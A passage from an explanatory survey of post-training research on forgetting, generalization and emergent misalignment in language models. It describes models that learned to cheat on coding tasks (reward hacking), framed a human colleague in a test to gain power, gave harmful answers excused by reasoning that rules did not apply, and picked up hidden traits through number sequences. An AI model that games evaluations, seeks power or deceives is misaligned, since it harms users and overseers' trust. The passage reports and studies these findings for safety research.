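Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might prevent forgetting. It trains the model on answers the model has just written, and it uses wrong answers as negative examples, making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two features on the chemistry questions.

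| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Supplied answers | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. 1–0 Reinforce trains the model on its own correct answers, and SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO. Both methods in the top row learned the task with less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence than those in the bottom row, and negative examples made little difference.

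However, the rows differ in who wrote the answers as well as in how fresh they were, because other models wrote the supplied answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that separates the two. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge, or Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The table compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The losses are averages over the other tasks, including two safety tests, and a negative loss is an improvement.

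| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

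Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler form of reinforcement learning also forgot little, though they learned less.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on their own correct answers, all sampled before training began. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's answers. When they instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the models learned about as much as with supplied answers and forgot little or nothing.

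This is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. A model's own correct answers follow the distribution in the first row of the three-answer example, which is the closest to the starting model of those that are always right. Training on them should therefore be close to ideal. Yet the small Llama model ended at a KL divergence of 39.3 from its starting point, compared with 4.1 with GRPO. It had evidently moved away from the distribution its training text came from, probably because it learned the particular answers in a fixed file. The file held at most five answers per prompt, and the model was trained on each one twice. Thinking Machines gave a similar explanation for a model that got worse after training on its own samples.

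### Two bell curves

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh samples with a simple example in which a model's output is a single number drawn from a mixture of two bell curves. One curve represents old knowledge and has 75% of the probability. The other represents the new task. The old curve already roughly fits its target, but the new one is in the wrong place.

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, which takes the data distribution as its first argument. In the simulation, it stretched the new curve towards the target and then took probability from the old curve, whose overlap with the old target fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which takes the model's distribution as its first argument. It shifted the new curve towards the target and left the old one largely unchanged.

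Let $\beta$ be the share of probability that a model gives to old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the training data contains only new behaviour, the supervised loss is lowest at $\beta = 0$, even though the model could represent both. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data shows old behaviour, the loss is lowest at $\beta = \lambda$, so mixing in old examples prevents the collapse. When the loss is instead the KL divergence with the model as its first argument, the target includes the old behaviour, and the loss is lowest when the model keeps it. But if $\beta$ is already very small, a batch of the model's samples may contain no old behaviour to reinforce.

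This explanation depends on the simulation's assumptions. When Chen and colleagues gave the model only one curve, reinforcement learning forgot more than supervised fine-tuning, with a loss of 0.70 against 0.64. With two curves, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far away. In the simulation, the old and new behaviours compete for the same probability, while in a language model they mostly occur on different prompts and interfere only through shared weights. *RL's Razor* also doesn't explain why a change on new prompts should damage old abilities.

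Both groups credit fresh samples with reducing forgetting, and both find that supervised training on answers from reinforcement learning causes little of it. They disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across models, methods and tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own old answers lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 on the knowledge task, but only 3.0 points at a divergence of 25.0 on instructions. Answers to the two tasks may differ a lot in length, which affects the total divergence. But on a single task, the small Llama model above also lost more with its own answers than with the larger model's, even though the divergence was lower.

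Other tests are just as mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each correlation was based on only six training runs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model retained more after reinforcement learning despite a larger divergence. However, they did not test the same relationship, because they measured the divergence on old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. They also looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that each model relied on to answer chemistry questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning relied on 68% of the heads that the original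 model used for these questions, and the fine-tuned model relied on 52%.

A model can forget even when it trains on fresh samples of its own. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics kept learning to solve some of its training problems while losing the ability to solve others, and its chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts fell.

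### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Training on another model's chat answers can damage mathematical ability even if the answers contain no mathematics. The 2026 study behind the pirate-speech experiment described earlier fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction-following and multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some did much worse on two mathematics tests, especially on the harder problems. Removing the mathematics from the chat data made no difference to these results.

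The researchers considered four explanations. One was that students copy a weak teacher's mistakes, but Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Another was that improbable text causes erratic weight updates. However, the improbability of the text correlated only weakly with the damage, and lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than chat answers even though the student assigned them lower probability.

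They also asked whether training had added noise to the weights, which should make a model worse everywhere. They trained the student on a mixture in which a label in the system prompt marked the other model's text. The student later did worse only under that label.

Their preferred explanation is that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but isn't good at reasoning in it. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their mathematics with headings and formula markup, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The strongest evidence is that a little training on chat answers the student had written before the experiment usually restored its mathematics quickly, although those answers had nothing to do with the tests. Starting the student's solution with text from its original version also helped, and this helped the student more than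 it helped Llama models. Models with a separate reasoning mode lost less ability if they trained only on final answers and reasoned in their old style at test time. Showing the teacher's answers in the training prompt prevented the damage in some students but not others.

As a control, the pirate experiment used off-policy text that the models had written themselves, and this text did little harm. This suggests that a different author can matter more than a different distribution. However, talking like a pirate changes a model's vocabulary more than its reasoning steps, and the comparison did not match the two kinds of text for distance from the student's normal output. The number lists also did little harm, even though they came from another author. Reasoning style explains both results better than authorship does. A stronger test would have a model write its own training text under a prompt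 that forces it to reason in an unfamiliar way.

The control also doesn't show that training on a model's own text is safe, because Chen and colleagues' models forgot a lot after training on theirs. Those models trained on one narrow task, at settings high enough to master it. At a lower learning rate, they forgot less but scored lower.

The researchers call their conclusion tentative. Most of their runs trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it got worse under both labels, and using its own old answers did not fully restore it. For a damaged Qwen model, allowing 64 attempts per problem narrowed but did not close the gap on olympiad mathematics, so some of the loss may not be just a change in style.

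*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that a model's familiarity with the training text affects how much it forgets. Training on solutions written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the Gemma model was already a finished assistant and the Qwen model was not, so they had different abilities to lose.

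### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorize?

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). In one of the paper's tasks, a model must combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with RL did better under the new rule than models trained with SFT. But RL started from a fine-tuned model and needed that stage to stabilize its answer format, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

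Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to training prompts that never changed, in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They added a test on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt gave the four moves new names. It solved 93% of the renamed puzzles when they accepted the old names. The model could still do the puzzle but had learned to ignore an instruction that was always the same in training. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved after different kinds of training.

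| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed with random symbols | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Brief fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instructions, and worked reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. Supplied text can therefore teach a skill that generalizes, but this reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They also tried penalties that keep a model close to its starting point. These helped less than varied prompts, so staying close is evidently not enough if the data lets a model ignore part of the question.

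The comparison also depends on when training stops. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that performance on changed tasks peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while scores on the original task kept rising. In a broader test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.3 on six benchmarks outside mathematics at its peak, 51.1 at the end of fine-tuning and 54.6 after reinforcement learning. They describe this as recovery, but the individual scores don't quite fit. Reinforcement learning barely changed the instruction-following score, which had fallen from 61.4 to 52.1 and ended at 52.3. It raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, from 65.7 to 71.4, well above the earlier 67.1. In the card game, reinforcement learning helped only when the fine-tuned model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems.

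Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, saw the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned models on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions, and scores on other subjects fell at first, then rose above the starting model's. Stopping after one pass would have made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it was. With the same number of updates, training on 2,500 examples eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, against 46.8% for training on 20,000 examples once. The next table shows how much the choice of training text mattered for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

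| Training text | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long, checked mathematical solutions | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |
| Lower-quality mathematical solutions | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

Training on solutions to even a simple game improved performance in science and programming, so the model must have learned something more general than mathematical facts, such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail. Smaller models trained on the same solutions tended to match their length without the same improvement. But safety got worse. The trained models' reasoning sometimes justified harmful answers, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues compare their models with the starting model, while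 Jin and colleagues compare theirs with the best point during fine-tuning, so their results don't directly conflict.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent rebuttal, concerns the amount of data. In earlier comparisons, a supervised model usually saw one correct answer per problem, while reinforcement learning used many. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one answer per problem did less well, and answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, gave worse results than answers from the student's own reinforcement-learned version. When they matched the total number of answers at about 138,000, of which some 98,000 were wrong, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning. A mixture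 of 90% answers from the reinforcement-learned version and 10% from the stronger model did better.

As in the Sokoban experiment, the best training text came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Scores on the twelve tasks may also partly reflect how the answers were formatted. After training on Qwen3-14B's text, the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%, probably because it often wrote answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

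The difference that the slogan describes therefore depends on the training examples and isn't a fixed property of the two methods. Supervised fine-tuning can generalize if the examples are varied, correct and numerous enough, and show reasoning that the student can use. Reinforcement learning gets much of this automatically, because the student writes the examples.

### Making supplied text more like the model's own

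These findings suggest that developers should move demonstrations closer to what the model would write. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) does this by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. The student is given only the question and writes an answer, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is a form of on-policy distillation in which the demonstration affects the training target only through the teacher's probabilities.

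On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one in its prompt. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The table compares the two training methods on other tasks.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
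|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about events of 2025, all details right | 0% | 80% | 89% |
| Indirect questions about the same events | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| Medical questions, reasoning model | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

The medical demonstrations contained no reasoning. Fine-tuning on them shortened the model's answers from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, while self-distillation kept them near 4,200. When one model learned three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills under self-distillation but lost them under supervised fine-tuning as each new task began. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than full self-distillation, so part of the benefit came from using text the student generated during training, not just from having a suitable teacher.

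The best results came from a token-level KL divergence loss with the teacher as the first argument. If fresh samples prevent forgetting even with that loss, the order of the arguments matters less than the two-bell-curve explanation suggests.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It scored four points higher than fine-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model, but it did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the demonstrations in its prompt. It had difficulty training a model to produce long reasoning if the model did not already do so. The student sometimes began with "Based on the text...", although it had been given no text, because the teacher had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed such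 phrases. Assuming that KL divergence predicts forgetting, the formula in *Denser ≠ Better* implies that self-distillation can still cause extra forgetting if a demonstration changes how the model distributes probability among right answers.

Changing the supervised loss takes less compute. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, the same weight used in the first version of LUFFY. In the self-distillation experiments, this reduced forgetting compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model still forgot a noticeable amount.

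Developers can also rewrite the data. *Towards On-Policy SFT* combines a modified loss with a method for bringing the training set closer to the model's distribution, and reports generalization comparable to DPO's. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, rewriting removed much of the damage, but the model still did better after reinforcement learning if it had not been fine-tuned on whole solutions.

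Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the source of the prefixes can matter as much as the source of the feedback. Nie deliberately damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with harsh fine-tuning on school mathematics, then used it as a teacher. The damaged model wrote short continuations of a student's own unfinished answers for the student to learn.

| Model | Mathematics | Truthfulness | Knowledge | Other abilities retained |
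|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Mild fine-tuning | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 100% |
| Harsh fine-tuning (the teacher) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 83% |
| Student of that teacher | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 99% |

The student did better than its teacher on every test, although the two models' outputs were equally far from the starting model's by a measure of word patterns. Nie concludes that the distance a model moves can't fully explain forgetting, but the measure wasn't KL divergence, so the result doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*. Beating this teacher was also easier than it sounds, because the teacher was worse than the starting model at everything. Mild fine-tuning on supplied solutions gave the best mathematics score with no overall loss elsewhere, so the intensity of training can matter more than who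 wrote the text.

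## How traits learned from supplied text carry over to other tasks

Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats people, even in conversations about subjects the training text never mentions. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of programs with hidden security flaws, each presented as the assistant's own reply to an ordinary request. The model might learn only to write flawed code. It might become more like an assistant that would give such replies, which would affect its answers to everything else. Or it might pick up statistical traces of whoever wrote the programs, which may be unrelated to the flaws.

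### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of open-ended questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

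Training on secure code had no such effect. A second control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. This is strong evidence for the second account, because the two datasets contained the same flaws and the same traces of their author, and differed only in what the replies implied about the assistant.

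Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance also produced broad misalignment.

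Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment breaks up a model's old character instead of installing a coherent bad one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models often failed to name their real developer and gave many different accounts of themselves. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave mostly accurate answers unless the prompt asked for a Python string.

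That exception fits a third view. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether one general direction towards misalignment explains the spread, and finds that misalignment depends strongly on how close a prompt is to the training data in the model's internal representation. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts harmless chat gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The misaligned answers were about subjects other than code. A model can therefore have a broadly bad character that appears only in contexts like those it was trained on.

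### Saying what the model rates as false

Fine-tuning a model on text that is wrong but not harmful can make it misaligned on unrelated questions, even if the model wrote the text itself. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them to be more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned the model on each. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst.

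The researchers attribute this to a conflict between what the model learns to say and what it still represents as true. But in that experiment, the answers the model most strongly rated as false were also the most absurd. A second experiment better separates falsity from absurdity. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model clearly favoured, and had the model write two sets of training text for each. For one set, they instructed it to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, the instructions described a world in which the false outcome was true. They removed the instructions before fine-tuning.

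The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Within that set, misalignment was higher when an internal measure of truth still favoured the real outcome more strongly after training, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions. The two sets also differed in wording, so tone may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice, the reverse of what we would expect from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' first experiment. However, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues' grader counted as incoherent, so it may have missed some of the misalignment in those models.

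### Misbehaviour the model found for itself

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the bad behaviour itself and the reward strengthens it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that this can also cause emergent misalignment. They trained models on Anthropic's coding tasks, which the models could pass by cheating (*reward hacking*). Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Later safety training removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

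Supplied text still played a part in this. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the models learned about the possible cheats either from the prompt or from synthetic documents used in earlier training. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. The table shows some of their most misaligned runs. The last column is for a test in which the model could frame a human colleague to gain power.

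| Model and source of the cheats | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.0–2.1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5–3.5% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2.1–2.7% | 15–25% |

Cheating does not account for all of the misalignment. A version of Olmo 7B trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, and training on the documents made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning.

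Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became misaligned in many of the domains they tried. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model can't have copied a bad character in detail from someone else's text. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, but safety training made no real difference in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model writes its own training text.

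The most recent of these studies found that traits carried over much less. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first gave gpt-oss-20b character training, which taught it to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those rules. One version rewarded answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the model without character training gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. The other version rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and character training didn't prevent that either.

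Yet the extreme answers typical of emergent misalignment stayed near zero in both versions. The models took harmful actions somewhat more often in simulated workplace tests, especially after the first version. Character training also made the models more likely to justify harmful answers by arguing that their rules did not apply, for example because an improvised blade is "just a small weapon". Such arguments appeared in the reasoning for 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without character training. The character-trained models seem to have learned excuses for particular requests and kept much of their character elsewhere.

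On open-ended questions, then, supplied insecure code had a far larger effect than the cheating that models found for themselves. But none of these studies trained one model on the same misbehaviour both ways. Several other differences could explain the gap:

- **The model.** The studies used different models, and in Golechha and colleagues' runs the spread varied from model to model. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, changed little when the prompt described the cheats.
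- **The offence.** Cheating on a test may be less closely associated with malice than hiding security flaws in a user's program.
- **The measurement.** Golechha and colleagues corrected the original tests for false positives and tested models at the peak of cheating. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader and stopped before answers became incoherent.
- **The context.** A rate near zero on standard questions may miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training tasks.

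### Traits in unrelated text

The third account, in which a model absorbs traces of the author, has its own experiment. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

1. A prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Its text never mentions the trait.
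3. A student model trains on the numbers.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks the cat, with replies like "Purrfect!"

The effect occurs only if the student starts from the same model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in the responses destroys the effect, so the signal doesn't lie in which numbers appear. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a smaller version, using a network that recognizes handwritten digits and also has some outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on digits, while the student sees only random noise and learns to copy only the teacher's meaningless outputs. The student still gets better at recognizing digits.

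Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights once it has the trait. Let $J$ record how much each copied output changes with each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference with one gradient step of size $\eta$, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

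$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never goes even partly against the teacher's change, and it goes partly in the same direction whenever the copied outputs differ from the student's own. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step can't weaken it.

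Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the strength of the trait is $2a + b$. Training for the trait moves the teacher's weights by $(2, 1)$. If the numbers the teacher generates depend only on $a$, training a student to copy them raises the student's $a$, which also strengthens the trait. In a model with a different starting point, the strength of the trait might be $-2a + b$, so copying the same numbers would weaken it.

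The guarantee covers only one step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the two directions may become misaligned as the student's weights change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that when the teacher moves far from the starting point, its signal becomes clearer, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three open models picked up traits when trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They did not pick up the traits when all the weights were trained, or when plain gradient descent replaced Adam, although it fitted the numbers about as well. The theorem describes plain gradient descent, so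 the guaranteed step in the right direction can evidently be too small to notice. Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

Traces of this kind can't easily explain Betley and colleagues' result, because Claude wrote the insecure code and GPT-4o learned from it. They are a greater concern when another version of the same model wrote the text. Tagade and colleagues took a misaligned GPT-4.1's statements about itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 on them. The newly trained model became slightly more misaligned on average than the model that wrote the statements. Training on statements from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The content of the misaligned model's statements could explain this just as well as hidden traces could. Training a model from another family on the same statements would help to separate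 the two explanations.

### Changing the prompt instead of the text

If the model learns from what a reply implies about the assistant, a developer can change the implication without changing the reply. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it when the model is in use. In their simplest dataset, the answers were correct and written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still replied in English. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, and the model still learned to write the code.

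The proposed mechanism is that the inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives a malicious reply a probability of 0.01 under its usual prompt and 0.9 under the inoculation prompt. Training raises the reply's score by an amount proportional to one minus its probability. That factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1 under the inoculation prompt, so training should change the model's general behaviour much less.

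Two findings support the explanation that inoculation prompts work by making the trained behaviour less surprising. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts worked better if they brought out the behaviour more strongly before training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common inoculation prompts often fail to bring out harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the untrained model refuses. In those cases, the prompt can't do much to make the behaviour less surprising.

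Azarbal and colleagues introduced *recontextualization*, which also changes the prompt between generating answers and training on them. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time when the prompt forbids cheating and 50% of the time when the prompt allows it. Training on the answers from the forbidding prompt, but under the permissive one, moves the 50% rate towards 10%, so the model learns to cheat less even when it has permission.

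Both methods deliberately make the data off-policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead used the inoculation prompt when the model wrote its answers and when it trained on them, and removed the prompt only for testing. *Conditional misalignment* reports that this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. When MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned on the result, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests.

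The suppressed trait can also come back. *Conditional misalignment* used a dataset that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of replies when the prompt contained a certain formatting instruction. Of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven did so at most 1% of the time. But the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was also present at test time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some models, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. For a different inoculation prompt, the only other wordings that brought the persona back were close paraphrases.

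*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains why some prompts revive suppressed behaviour. Prompts revived it more strongly if they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. Similar internal states predicted this better than similar wording or meaning did, though the evidence is only correlational. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the behaviour by pairing the harmless training examples with various other system prompts, including direct negations of the inoculation prompt.

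### The same misbehaviour from different authors

*Conditional misalignment* also contains the most direct tests of whether it matters who wrote the training text. It compares models trained on the same requests and the same kind of bad answer, written either by the model itself or by another model. It makes this comparison both with plain requests and with requests that give an educational reason, which works as an inoculation. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions. In the last two columns, the test prompts imitated the educational requests.

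| Model and task | Plain, other author | Plain, own text | Educational, other author | Educational, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 57.7% | 28.7% | 8.0% | 0% |
| The same, with answers collected differently | 35.8% | 26.2% | 7.3% | 0.05% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | 56.3% | 76.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | 51.4% | 46.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

When training used plain requests, a model's own text sometimes caused less misalignment than text from other sources and sometimes more, but it always caused a lot. Its own text caused less every time when the requests were educational. The prompts probably explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 wrote its insecure code in reply to educational requests, so that code was on-policy only when training used the same kind of request.

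A finer test used false answers to trivia questions from five models. The researchers ranked the answers to each question by familiarity, meaning how probable they were under the model to be trained, and built a dataset from each rank. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on these datasets with an inoculation prompt that described wrong answers as a game, and tested it under the same prompt. Misalignment rose from 0.2% with the most familiar answers to 8.7% with the second least familiar, and was 7.4% with the least familiar. Without the inoculation prompt in training, misalignment was between 17.9% and 24.9% for every rank, and slightly lower for less familiar text. Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern.

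This fits the idea that models generalize from the parts of their training text that they predict poorly. When the prompt requests a false answer, a model has little to learn from one much like its own, but another author's false answer still contains something the prompt doesn't account for. Without such a prompt, the falsehood itself is the main thing the model fails to predict, whoever wrote it. However, the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the five models also gave different kinds of false answers. Asked for Mars's position from the Sun, GPT-4.1 answered eleventh and Qwen3-32B answered 47th. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that how wrong an answer is could matter too.

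## Whether a model can tell its own text from inserted text

In the trivia experiment, models learned different things from familiar and unfamiliar answers when an inoculation prompt was present, but that doesn't mean a model can report which text came from someone else. Developers need to know whether it can, because in some honesty training they insert a mistake into the model's turn and then ask the model about it, and in some safety tests they insert misconduct to see whether the model continues it.

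A model can respond to inserted text in four ways. It can detect the insertion when asked, disown the text unprompted, gradually return to its usual view without comment, or accept the text as something it meant to say. One model can do several of these in the same conversation.

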